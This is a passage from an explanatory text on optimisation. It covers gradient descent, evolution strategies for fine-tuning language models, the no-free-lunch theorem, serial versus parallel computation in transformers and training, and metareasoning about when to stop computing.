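With the best choice of t, the objective falls by at least (g·u)<sup>2</sup>/(2K). If u points straight down the gradient, this guaranteed decrease is |g|<sup>2</sup>/(2K). For a random u, it averages |g|<sup>2</sup>/(2Kn), because the squared components of g in n perpendicular directions add up to |g|<sup>2</sup>, so the squared component in a random direction averages |g|<sup>2</sup>/n. The guaranteed decrease from one gradient step is therefore n times the average for a random step.

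This loss has two causes. On a perfectly straight slope, a unit step in a typical random direction achieves about 1/√n of the best possible drop, or 3% for a thousand numbers. On a curved surface, the step must also be about √n times shorter, and the two effects together give the factor n.

The comparison is meaningful because computing a gradient takes far less computation than n evaluations. *Backpropagation* does this by applying the chain rule backwards through the calculation. Take f = (x + y)z at x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4. The computer first calculates a = x + y = 5 and f = az = 20. Going backwards, f changes by 4 for each unit of a and by 5 for each unit of z. Since a rises by 1 when either x or y rises by 1, the derivatives for x and y are both 4. The computer works out the derivative for a once and uses it twice, as Held–Karp does with a partial route.

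In a neural network, billions of derivatives share intermediate results in this way, and each operation in the forward pass adds only a small, fixed amount of work to the backward pass. Computing the value and the whole gradient together takes about as much computation as three evaluations, whatever the size of the network, which is why training takes 6N operations per token and inference takes 2N. Finding the gradient by changing one parameter at a time would take 10 billion evaluations in a model with 10 billion parameters. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved in 1983 that, for any function built from ordinary arithmetic, computing the value and all the derivatives takes at most about five times as many operations as computing the value alone. Backpropagation needs extra memory to store the intermediate results of the forward pass, or extra computation to recompute them. It also needs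 an objective with useful derivatives, which a mark of "right" or "wrong" does not have.

What gradient descent guarantees follows from the same inequality. Each step of the right length lowers f by at least |g|<sup>2</sup>/(2K), and f can't fall below its minimum f\*. After T steps, at least one of the points visited must therefore satisfy

$$|g|^2 \leq \frac{2K\,\big(f(x_0) - f^*\big)}{T}.$$

The number n does not appear. Gradient descent will therefore come close to a *stationary point*, where the gradient is zero, but this may be a local minimum, or a saddle that is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others. On Nesterov's polynomial for dividing stones, it can stop at a stationary point without determining whether an equal division exists.

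If f is convex, every stationary point is a global minimum. After T steps, the value is within KR<sup>2</sup>/(2T) of the minimum, where R is the distance from the starting point to the solution. For K = 1 and R = 10, 5,000 steps guarantee an error of at most 0.01, however many inputs f has.

### Evolution strategies on language models

By this reasoning, searching without gradients should be hopeless for a language model with billions of parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried it on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They were *fine-tuning* the models, which means training them further for a particular task. In each round of their *evolution strategy*, the computer makes m = 30 copies of the model, adds small random noise ε to all the parameters of each copy, and scores every copy on the task. It then updates the original parameters θ:

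$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, \varepsilon_i$$

Here α sets the size of the step, and z<sub>i</sub> is how many standard deviations copy i scored above or below the average. The model moves towards the noise of the better copies and away from the noise of the worse ones.

The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Qiu and colleagues compared the evolution strategy with PPO and GRPO, two *reinforcement learning* methods that use backpropagation to make high-scoring answers more likely. With the same number of training evaluations, the evolution strategy raised accuracy across seven models by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. Earlier evolution strategies had used 10,000 copies or more for models with at most a few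 million parameters.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026), by a different group, also reports higher accuracy than with GRPO on four tasks, though by smaller margins.

| Model and task | Source | Before | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | Qiu and colleagues | 0.1% | 14.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Countdown | Qiu and colleagues | 31.2% | 66.8% | 54.2% |
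| Qwen3-4B, Countdown | Hoy and colleagues | 20.5% | 78.6% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | Hoy and colleagues | 61.8% | 74.0% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, chemistry | Hoy and colleagues | 63.4% | 76.5% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, reading comprehension | Hoy and colleagues | 83.7% | 88.1% | 86.6% |

An answer in Countdown is either right or wrong, so GRPO has to estimate a gradient from sampled answers, and that estimate is noisy too. These results therefore don't show that random directions beat exact gradients.

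Exact gradients are available when a model learns to predict text, and the evolution strategy takes a lot of compute on this task. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch with between 2 and 1,048,576 noisy copies per round. With the most copies, its prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data. But that run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer, and the two networks had different designs. With two copies, the model did much worse.

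For fine-tuning, Sarkar and colleagues reduced the computation in each round by building the noise for each weight matrix from two thin matrices. The copies can then share most of their matrix multiplications, which made training about a hundred times faster for large populations. A model with 14 billion parameters improved from 13% to 30% on a 2024 mathematics contest after 12 hours of training on 32 GPUs.

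### Why thirty copies can be enough

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, split each update into a useful part along the gradient and a sideways part perpendicular to it. On a straight slope, the useful part has an expected length of α, however many copies there are. The sideways part has a length of about

$$\alpha \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{m}}.$$

With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the sideways part is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. The two would be equally long only with about as many copies as parameters, so the factor n remains.

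Moving sideways does no harm, however, where the objective is flat. Leaving aside some noise in the scores, the analysis by Dailey and colleagues gives an expected improvement per round of roughly

$$\alpha |g| - \frac{\alpha^2}{2m} \operatorname{tr} Q,$$

where tr Q is the total downward curvature over all directions. The update helps if m is larger than α tr Q/(2|g|). If every direction were equally curved, tr Q would grow in proportion to n, and so would the number of copies needed. If only a few thousand directions are curved, the billions of flat ones add nothing to the total.

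Independent evidence indicates that fine-tuning depends on few directions. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that adjusting a small number of combined parameters could work as well as adjusting all of them. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, cite later work in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to only 13 parameters. Qiu and colleagues had offered low dimensionality only as a possible explanation. Dailey and colleagues then measured the improvement per round on small Sudoku puzzles with a 7-billion-parameter model. It levelled off at around 30 copies, as their formula predicts if the total curvature is small.

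Partway through these runs, all 30 copies scored worse than the original model, yet the original kept improving. The update depends only on how the copies compare with each other, so it can use differences between copies even when all of them are worse than the original. With much less noise, some copies beat the original, but training was slower because random variation in the scores hid the real differences between copies.

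Hoy and colleagues found that the sideways movement behaves like a random walk, with a squared distance of α<sup>2</sup>nT/m after T rounds. For their 4-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts a distance of about 87 after 100 rounds, and they measured 87.3. GRPO moved the same model by 1.0.

Directions that are flat for one task may matter for another. After Hoy and colleagues used the evolution strategy to train the model on all four tasks in turn, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while with GRPO it rose to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy scored higher, at 81.9% against GRPO's 78.4%.

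*Hyper-ES* (2026) calls the direct method "ineffective and unstable" for large language models, because almost all of each update is perpendicular to the useful direction. Dailey and colleagues agree about the direction of the updates, but the measured gains are hard to reconcile with "ineffective". There is more evidence that the method is unstable. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, the model lost much of what it had learned on earlier tasks when it had 300 rounds per task instead of 100.

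The number of copies needed also depends on how the task is scored. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work that used a graded score instead of a right-or-wrong one and needed only a single pair of opposite perturbations. The paper attributes failures with few copies to converting each score to a z-score, its distance from the mean in standard deviations. When two copies score differently, z is always +1 for the better and −1 for the worse, so a tiny accidental difference causes as large a step as a real one.

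Gradient-free search therefore fails in high dimensions when most of the dimensions matter, but the number of parameters doesn't show how many do. These experiments also don't contradict the lower bound for Lipschitz functions, because an evolution strategy improves a model locally and doesn't guarantee a global optimum.

### No free lunch

No search method is better than another when there is no regularity to exploit. David Wolpert and William Macready published a formal version of this result, the *no-free-lunch theorem*, in the 1990s. It assumes a finite set of candidates, a finite set of possible values, and black-box algorithms that never test a candidate twice. All such algorithms have the same average performance over all functions from candidates to values, by any measure based on the values they find.

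Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give a sharper version. All algorithms have the same average performance over a set of functions if and only if the functions are equally likely and the set is *closed under permutation*. A set is closed under permutation if, for every function in it, it also contains every function that assigns the same values to the candidates in a different order.

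In a simple example, one of three boxes contains a prize. There are three possible functions, one for each place the prize could be, and swapping the contents of the boxes turns one into another. Opening an empty box gives no hint about which of the other two holds the prize, so a search in any order opens two boxes on average to find it.

The theorem does not imply that all algorithms are equally good on real problems. Igel and Toussaint argue that the classes of problems that arise in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation, and that very few sets of functions are. With three candidates and two possible values, there are eight functions and 255 non-empty sets of them, of which only 15 are closed under permutation. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) points out that the theorem also does not cover algorithms that can revisit candidates. For functions of real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch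 Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no such theorem holds except in a few extreme cases.

The no-free-lunch theorem rarely applies to real problems, as delivery routes show. A map with ten stops has 45 distances between pairs of stops, and these determine the lengths of all 181,440 round trips. If those lengths were shuffled at random among the trips, the result would almost never be consistent with any set of 45 distances. Trips that share most of their legs also tend to have similar lengths, so testing one gives information about others. The theorem doesn't cover the Held–Karp algorithm at all, because the algorithm uses the 45 distances directly instead of testing complete trips.

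## Why more hardware does not always make optimisation faster

Reusing partial results, pruning and using gradients all reduce the number of operations an optimisation needs. Extra processors reduce only the elapsed time, and the size of the reduction depends on how many operations have to wait for the results of others.

### Work and depth

The *work* of a computation is its total number of operations, and its serial depth, or *depth*, is the number of operations in the longest chain in which each depends on the one before. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. A processor that keeps a running total does them one after another, so the depth is 1,023. If 512 processors instead add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs until one is left, they finish in ten rounds. The work is the same, but the depth is 10. A million processors would still need ten rounds.

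The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the effect on running time in 1967. Suppose that a fraction s of a job has to run serially and that the rest divides perfectly among P processors. *Amdahl's law* gives the speed-up over a single processor:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/P}$$

If a job needs 100 hours on one processor, and 5 of those hours are serial work that can't be split between processors, then 20 processors finish it in 5 + 95/20 = 9.75 hours. The serial work keeps the total above 5 hours however many processors are added, so 1,000 processors still take 5.1 hours, which is more than half the time taken by 20.

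Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with larger machines usually take on larger problems. If the parallel part grows to 95,000 hours and the serial part stays at 5 hours, a thousand processors finish the job in 100 hours and are all busy for 95 of them.

### Which searches run in parallel

Extra processors speed up a search most when its candidates can be tested independently. With 1,280 processors, Kool and colleagues could have sampled all 1,280 routes for a map in about the time it takes to sample one. The 1.5 billion Othello positions that Takizawa had to solve are also separate problems, so 1,300 processor cores could in principle do in a year what would take one core 1,300 years.

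Gradient descent is hard to speed up by adding processors, because each step starts at the point the previous step reached. In a run of 5,000 steps, extra processors can compute each gradient faster, but they still have to compute the 5,000 gradients one after another.

Many methods have both serial and parallel parts. An evolution strategy can score all 30 copies of a model at once, but the next round can't start until the model has been updated. In value iteration, a billion processors could update every state of the thirty-machine factory at once, but up to 688 sweeps would still have to run one after another when γ is 0.99. The Held–Karp algorithm needs only about twenty successive rounds to make its 45 million extensions for twenty stops, because a path through k stops depends only on paths through k − 1.

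Some methods save work by making steps depend on each other. Alpha-beta pruning can skip replies to move B only because it already has a value for move A. A program that searches both moves at once may finish sooner, but it does more work because it doesn't have that value yet and so examines replies that a serial search would have skipped.

### Inherently serial problems

Depth depends on the method, so a different method may solve the same problem with less depth, as in the example of the 1,024 numbers. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) that no such method exists for many problems in machine learning.

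Liu and colleagues model parallel computation with *threshold circuits*, which are networks of gates that compute AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates corresponds to the amount of hardware, and the circuit's depth, which is the length of its longest path, corresponds to time. A problem is in the class TC<sup>i</sup> if circuits with polynomially many gates and depth of order (log n)<sup>i</sup> can solve it for inputs of length n. Circuits in TC<sup>0</sup> therefore have constant depth, however long the input. TC is the union of all these classes. Liu and colleagues call a problem *parallel* if it is in TC and *inherently serial* if it is not.

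The standard example is the *circuit value problem*, which asks for the output of a given circuit of logic gates on a given input. The obvious method evaluates the gates one at a time. The problem is *P-complete*, meaning that it is in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and a computer can easily translate every other problem in P into it. If it were in TC, every other problem in P would be too. Most researchers believe that TC is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it.

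Liu and colleagues extend the claim to simulating many moving particles, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions. The case for mathematics is weaker than the others because it rests mainly on a resemblance between a circuit and the network of dependent steps in a school arithmetic problem. The definition of parallel is also strict. A method that reduced n dependent steps to √n would turn a million steps into a thousand, but it would not put the problem in TC because √n grows faster than any power of log n.

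A transformer with 96 layers performs 96 layers of computation in one pass, whether the prompt has a hundred tokens or ten thousand. Each layer consists of sums, products and comparisons at limited precision, which threshold circuits can do in constant depth even when a sum runs over every token in the context. A fixed number of layers therefore has constant depth in total, which puts a single pass in TC<sup>0</sup>. William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and David Chiang proved versions of this result. If TC is indeed smaller than P, no fixed transformer can solve every instance of an inherently serial problem in one pass. Wider layers could compensate for missing depth, but the width might have to grow exponentially.

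A *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, removes this limit. The model needs a new pass for each token it writes, and each pass uses the tokens written in earlier passes. Liu and colleagues give the example of a text of 32,768 tokens. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so a model with 96 layers processes it in 96 serial steps. Writing a text of the same length takes 32,768 × 96, or about 3.1 million, serial steps. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm if its chain of thought may grow polynomially with the size of the problem.

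Running a network many times in a row doesn't always add useful depth. A *diffusion model* starts with random noise and removes it over many steps to produce an image or a text. Liu and colleagues prove that if each step is in TC<sup>0</sup> and the output has a fixed size, the model can reliably solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>, even with infinitely many steps. This is because the steps converge on a limit, and a fixed number of them gets close enough. The proof assumes a well-trained network and may not apply if the output grows with the problem.

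Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument, like the results on NP-hard problems, concerns the worst case, so a parallel method may solve most of the instances people encounter. They note that an approximate answer may need much less depth than an exact one, and that the distinction between parallel and serial problems would disappear if TC equalled P. For problems harder than those in P, the main obstacle is probably the exponential amount of work rather than the depth. They also call for more experiments on how much serial computation helps in practice. In one simulated robot task they cite, an eight-layer network outperformed a four-layer network that was 16 times as wide.

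### One long chain or many short ones

With a fixed token budget, a language model can write one long chain of thought or several shorter ones in parallel. If it writes several, the final answer can be the most common one (a majority vote) or one that passes a *verifier*, a program or model that checks answers.

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a task that should require depth. The model receives a randomly ordered list of links between numbered points. The points form two separate networks, and the model must say which of two target points is in the same network as a given starting point. A random guess is right half the time.

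There is a proof that one chain of polynomial length can solve this task, while a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than guessing. The proof assumes that some problems solvable with very little memory are outside TC<sup>0</sup>, which is also unproven. Voting doesn't help because a majority gate can count the votes, which adds only one layer to a constant-depth circuit.

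In the experiments, the points formed a series of junctions. A short path and a longer one led from each junction to the next, and a third path led to a dead end. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small transformers to write out the shortest route. These models couldn't see in advance which path was the short one, so they in effect guessed at every junction. The first junction offers three paths and each later one offers four unexplored paths, including the other path back. With d junctions, the chance of guessing the whole shortest route is therefore

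$$\frac{1}{3 \times 4^{d-1}},$$

or one in 768 for d = 5. About 530 independent chains would give an even chance that at least one succeeds, and every further junction quadruples that number. A model that had learned to search and backtrack from wrong turns reached perfect accuracy with a single, longer chain.

Three larger models with 32 billion parameters each needed about a thousand tokens per chain to do better than guessing, partly because they used many tokens to describe their approach. Voting over shorter chains achieved little. Mirtaheri and colleagues add that lengthening chains brings diminishing returns, and that once chains are long enough, it is better to use extra compute for more chains. Longer chains also require more computation per token, because attention has to process more context.

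*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) also found that sequential reasoning did much better than voting. Each model had a table of words with a number for each. In every turn it received one or more of the words and had to add their numbers to a running total. For a model with 12 billion parameters, a majority vote over direct answers that used as many tokens in total as a chain of thought was slightly more accurate than a single direct answer, but far less accurate than the chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed to add four numbers in a single turn, while DeepSeek-R1, the version that reasons first, managed more than a hundred.

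Addition, however, is in TC<sup>0</sup>. As Sinha and colleagues point out, a transformer could in theory learn to add the whole list in one pass, so their result shows only what these models had learned. They therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which researchers believe is a problem outside TC<sup>0</sup>. Without a chain of thought, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices. But multiplying two matrices takes a fixed number of operations, so this failure doesn't confirm the theory either.

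A long sequence of attempts can also stop making progress. In *sequential refinement*, a model repeatedly writes a new complete answer after reading earlier answers, or a summary or critique of them. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods with three models on two sets of olympiad mathematics problems and one set of games. Within the first four rounds, an average of 53.8% of runs entered an *attractor*, a group of similar answers that they were then unlikely to leave.

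Getting stuck does no harm if the answer is right. To estimate how often the answer was wrong, Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same question that had both ended in attractors. In 15.4% of the pairs, exactly one run was stuck with only wrong answers. Since each pair has two runs, at least 7.7% of attractors were wrong even though the model could have found a right answer. About three quarters of all runs ended in an attractor, so escaping the wrong ones could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points.

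When Rance and colleagues switched at random between three models, the share of runs that got stuck early fell by 21.2 percentage points. Runs with mixed models also found a right answer at some stage for 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than the same number of independent attempts, but they abandoned right answers more often. The final answers improved, by about two points, only when the team balanced mixing with using the strongest model alone. The team didn't test any frontier models.

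These results differ because the tasks differ in how much each step depends on the previous one. In the network task, each step of a chain finds a link that the next step needs, so a short chain ends before it has followed enough links. A second attempt at an olympiad problem doesn't need the first. Reading the first attempt may help, but it may also lead the model to repeat a mistake that a fresh attempt would have avoided.

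The number of attempts needed also depends on how often a single attempt succeeds. If one attempt in ten succeeds and a verifier recognises right answers, 22 independent attempts have a 90% chance of producing at least one. If one in 768 succeeds, the same chance requires about 1,770 attempts. Majority voting works reliably only when the right answer is more common than any other. If 40% of the answers are right and 60% agree on the same wrong answer, extra votes make the wrong result more certain.

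The evidence on mathematics is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite experiments on four benchmarks in which longer chains consistently beat voting with the same number of tokens, while Sinha and colleagues cite work in which independent sampling was highly competitive. The results probably differ because solving a mathematics problem requires both a promising approach, which independent attempts can find, and a derivation long enough to reach the solution.

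### How serial steps limit training

Training a language model is a form of gradient descent, so the updates have to happen one after another. Within each update, the data must also pass through the layers in order and then back. But different processors can work in parallel on different parts of the *batch*, the set of tokens over which the computer averages the gradient.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, explain how a larger batch can replace serial steps. Under ideal conditions, one step with twice the batch and twice the step size makes as much progress as two ordinary steps. This works while the gradient is noisy, but once the average is accurate, more data hardly changes it. They use an approximation that Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

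$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + B/b}$$

Here ΔL is the improvement from one step with batch size b, ΔL<sub>max</sub> is the improvement with an infinitely large batch, and B is the *critical batch size*. If B stays constant, reaching a given improvement takes 1 + B/b times the smallest possible number of steps and 1 + b/B times the smallest possible number of tokens.

| Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Tokens processed, as a multiple of the minimum |
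|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 | 11 |

A developer who goes from the critical batch size to ten times that needs ten times as many processors to keep each step equally fast, but finishes only 1.8 times as fast.

The critical batch size rises as a model improves, because it takes more data to detect the remaining errors. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect it to grow roughly as the sixth root of training compute when developers balance model size and data well. With ten times the compute, the batch could be about 1.5 times as large, but the number of training tokens would grow 3.2 times, so the run would need about 2.1 times as many steps. They also cite a group that found faster growth, roughly as the cube root, which would still raise the number of steps by about half. In either case, each step has to be faster for the larger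 run to finish in the same time.

Each step has a minimum duration, however many chips the developer buys. In one simplified model, every layer needs two matrix multiplications on the forward pass and two on the backward pass, so a network with 100 layers needs 400 in series. The minimum measured time for one multiplication on an A100 chip is about 4.5 microseconds. The calculation uses 9 microseconds per multiplication to include communication between chips, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

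About 2.2 billion such steps fit into three months. With four million tokens per batch, the model can be trained on at most 8.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for balancing model size and data, that is enough for 4.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters. By the 6N rule, training a model of this size takes about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> operations. A larger run of this kind could not finish within three months, however many chips it used.

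Long before that, chips start waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that, with typical connections between H100 chips, this waiting begins to waste a significant share of computing capacity in runs of around 10<sup>28</sup> operations. That was about a hundred times the largest run when they wrote, and developers would reach it in about three years at the growth rate of the time. Extra chips still help at this stage, but less than proportionally. In one case they describe, eight times as many chips do about four times as much work. Extra chips stop helping once the minimum duration of a step becomes the limit.

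These figures come from a theoretical model, and the 10<sup>31</sup> limit is sensitive to its assumptions. The limit grows with the square of the training time and the batch size, and falls with the square of the number of layers and the delay per multiplication. Allowing six months instead of three would quadruple it. Cutting the delay tenfold would raise it a hundredfold, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that anything like present technology could cut the delay by more than that. Beyond that point, developers would need methods that make larger batches useful, or models with fewer, wider layers.

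## When to keep computing and when to act

Steps that can't run in parallel delay the decision, and the van stays at the depot while the computer works. Anyone who optimises must therefore also decide when to stop. Between 1988 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory that treats each computation as an action whose benefit is weighed against the time it takes. Reasoning about which computations to perform is called *metareasoning*.

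### The value of a computation

At any moment the decision-maker has a *default action*, the one that looks best so far. A computation improves the decision only if it replaces this action with a better one. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, give Russell and Wefald's definition of the net value of a computation S, which in slightly simplified notation is

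$$V(S) = U(\alpha_S) - U(\alpha) - TC(|S|).$$

Here α is the default action, α<sub>S</sub> is the action that looks best after the computation S, and U is how good an action is if taken immediately. TC is the loss from waiting for S to finish. Nobody knows the result of a computation beforehand, so the decision-maker must use the expected value of V, the *value of computation*. The ideal rule is to keep performing the computation with the highest expected net value until no computation's expected net value is positive, and then take the default action.

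A computation can be informative and still have almost no value. Working out which of two nearly equal routes is shorter resolves uncertainty but may save only a few metres of driving. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) constructs problems in which choosing the most informative computation achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best available value.

### A worked example

Suppose a delivery earns £100 if it arrives on time and nothing otherwise. On the usual road, the van arrives on time for half of its trips. The dispatcher could also use a new road, and she considers every on-time rate from 0 to 100% equally likely for it. She can simulate trips on the new road, and each simulated trip has the same chance of being on time as a real one. Each simulation causes a delay that costs her 50p.

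After n simulations, s of them on time, her best estimate of the new road's on-time rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Before any simulations, each road is worth £50. The first simulation has an even chance of coming out on time. If it does, her estimate rises to two thirds and the new road is worth £66.67. Otherwise, her estimate falls to one third and she keeps to the usual road for £50. Her average earnings rise to £58.33, a gain of £8.33 from a simulation that costs 50p.

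A second simulation adds nothing by itself, because it can't give her a reason to switch roads. If she arrives on time in the first and late in the second, the estimate returns to one half and the roads are equal again. A third simulation can then break the tie.

| Simulations | Expected earnings | Earnings minus cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £50.00 | £50.00 |
| 1 | £58.33 | £57.83 |
| 2 | £58.33 | £57.33 |
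| 3 | £60.00 | £58.50 |
| 4 | £60.00 | £58.00 |
| 5 | £60.71 | £58.21 |
| 7 | £61.11 | £57.61 |

If she has to choose the number in advance, she should run three. The fourth and fifth together would earn her another 71p and cost £1. Even if she knew the new road's rate exactly, her expected earnings would rise only to £62.50.

She does slightly better by deciding after each simulation whether to run another. Two times out of three, the first two simulations agree, so a third can't change her choice. Skipping it in those cases saves 33p on average.

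The example is an instance of a model in *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014). *Selecting Computations* proves that the best policy never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, where λ is the value of the known option and c is the cost of a simulation, both as fractions of the prize. For the dispatcher, the limit is 47. The limit exists because, after n simulations, one more is worth at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3), which eventually falls below c and stays there.

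A simpler rule, the *myopic* policy, assumes that the next computation will be the last. It would stop after one simulation here, because the second has no value on its own. Hay and colleagues show that whenever the myopic policy continues, the best policy does too, but that the myopic policy often stops far too early. Game-playing programs that simulate future moves have the same problem. According to *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012), a single simulation is frequently worth less than the time it takes, even when several together are worth the time they take.

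The best policy can also use more computing time than the decision is worth. Suppose the dispatcher knows that the new road's on-time rate is either one third or two thirds. If each simulation takes little enough time, running another is worthwhile whenever the on-time and late results are nearly balanced, because she can't recover the time she has already used. The results are unlikely to stay nearly balanced for long, but they could do so through any number of simulations.

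### Anytime algorithms

The dispatcher could stop whenever she liked because she always had a default action. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term *anytime algorithm* in 1988 for methods with this property. An anytime algorithm returns an answer whenever someone stops it, gives better answers the longer it runs, and can pause and resume with almost no overhead. One example starts with any delivery route and keeps making changes that shorten it. The Held–Karp algorithm doesn't qualify, because it has only partial routes until it finishes.

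A *performance profile* records the expected quality of an algorithm's answer after each amount of running time, usually based on statistics from earlier problems. Boddy and Dean used these profiles to divide a robot courier's computing time between two algorithms, one for ordering its stops and one for finding paths between them. According to Schut and Wooldridge, the scheduler gave each slice of time to whichever algorithm's answer would improve more. Boddy and Dean proved that this allocation is optimal if every profile shows diminishing returns. The dispatcher's simulations don't show diminishing returns, because the third adds more than the second.

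Some algorithms must be given the deadline before they start. Russell and Subramanian use a simple construction to remove this requirement. The computer runs the program designed for a deadline of one second, then the ones for two, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. On a machine four times as fast, this does at least as well as a program given the deadline in advance. For a deadline of t, the first program designed for t or longer was designed for less than 2t, and the runs up to and including it would take less than 4t in total on the original machine, so the faster machine finishes them in time.

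### Judging the program instead of the action

Economists and philosophers usually call an agent rational if it always takes the action with the highest expected value. No real machine can do this in a complicated environment, because working out the action takes time. Russell and Subramanian also reject a standard that asks for the best sequence of computations in each decision, since choosing that sequence takes time too. They propose to judge the program. For a machine M that can run the set of programs ℒ<sub>M</sub>, the *bounded-optimal* program is

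$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E),$$

where V is the average score that program l achieves when it runs on M in the environments E. The score includes any loss from slow thinking, such as running out of time on a chess clock.

The paper illustrates this with three rules for the same decision. The fast rule takes two seconds and scores 0.2, the medium rule takes five and scores 0.5, and the slow rule takes seven and scores 0.7. With a known deadline of six seconds, the best program runs only the medium rule, and with eight seconds it runs only the slow one. If the deadline is instead equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds, the slow rule finishes only 30% of the time and scores 0.21 on average. The medium rule averages 0.25, and no other program built from the three rules does better.

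In a simulated mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian compared the best single address-reading network with a sequence of networks from quick to slow. The next letter could arrive at any time, and the machine then had to act on the best reading it had. At about six letters a minute, the sequence performed about 7% better on the same hardware because it had a rough answer ready when a letter arrived early. That reason matters more than the exact figure, since they assumed how accuracy rises with running time instead of measuring it on real networks.

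Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, points out that a finite machine can run only a finite number of programs, so a best one must exist. Finding it is much harder, because a computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> different programs. Russell and Subramanian could construct the best program for their sorter because they considered only sequences of rules from a given list.

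### Deciding how long to decide

Choosing how long to optimise is itself an optimisation problem. Tuisov gives equations for the ideal policy and notes that solving them is generally as hard as solving the original search problem. Russell and Subramanian think it is often harder. A decision-maker could try to optimise the time spent on this choice as well, then the time spent on that second optimisation, and so on without end.

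The philosopher David Thorstad discusses this regress in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022). The replies he reviews include weakening the standard of rationality and calling an act rational if the deliberation that produced it was rational. Thorstad prefers to assess the act and the deliberation separately, so that a person can sensibly decide to stop thinking and still choose badly.

Engineers usually stop the regress with a rule that takes almost no time to apply and that they have optimised in advance. This is amortised optimisation applied to the decision when to stop. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, trained such a rule. For each possible computation, it calculates the gain if this computation were the last and the gain from knowing everything. The true benefit lies between the two, so the rule takes a weighted average and subtracts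 a charge for the time. (A third quantity, the gain from knowing everything relevant to that computation, helps in larger problems.)

For a dispatcher who has seen one on-time result, the first of these gains is zero and the second is £4.17. Training only has to find a few weights, and if it gave the second gain a weight of one quarter, another simulation would be worth £1.04 under the rule, more than the 50p it costs. A dispatcher following the rule would therefore keep simulating where the myopic policy stops.

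Callaway and colleagues tested the rule on choices among two to five options with unknown success rates, varying the penalty for each computation. With those penalties subtracted, the rule's score was 99.1% of the best possible policy's.

| Policy | Average score after costs |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 |
| Learned rule | 0.654 |
| Myopic policy | 0.60 |
| Always computing as long as allowed | 0.20 |

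Callaway and colleagues also simulated an emergency manager with 24 hours to decide which of up to thirty cities to evacuate before a tornado. Each weather simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours, while the rule needed 1 to 3 milliseconds to choose which city to simulate next. The rule led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations evenly. This case favours the rule because running a simulation takes so much longer than choosing one. The rule also had an exact model of how each computation would change the decision-maker's beliefs, which most real systems lack.

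### Habits and plans in animals and people

A rat that presses a lever for food may be planning or acting from habit. If it is planning, it predicts that the lever will bring food and judges whether it wants any. Experimenters distinguish the two by making the food unattractive after training, for instance by pairing it with illness, and then offering the lever again without delivering food. Rats press less if their training was moderate, but often keep pressing if it was long.

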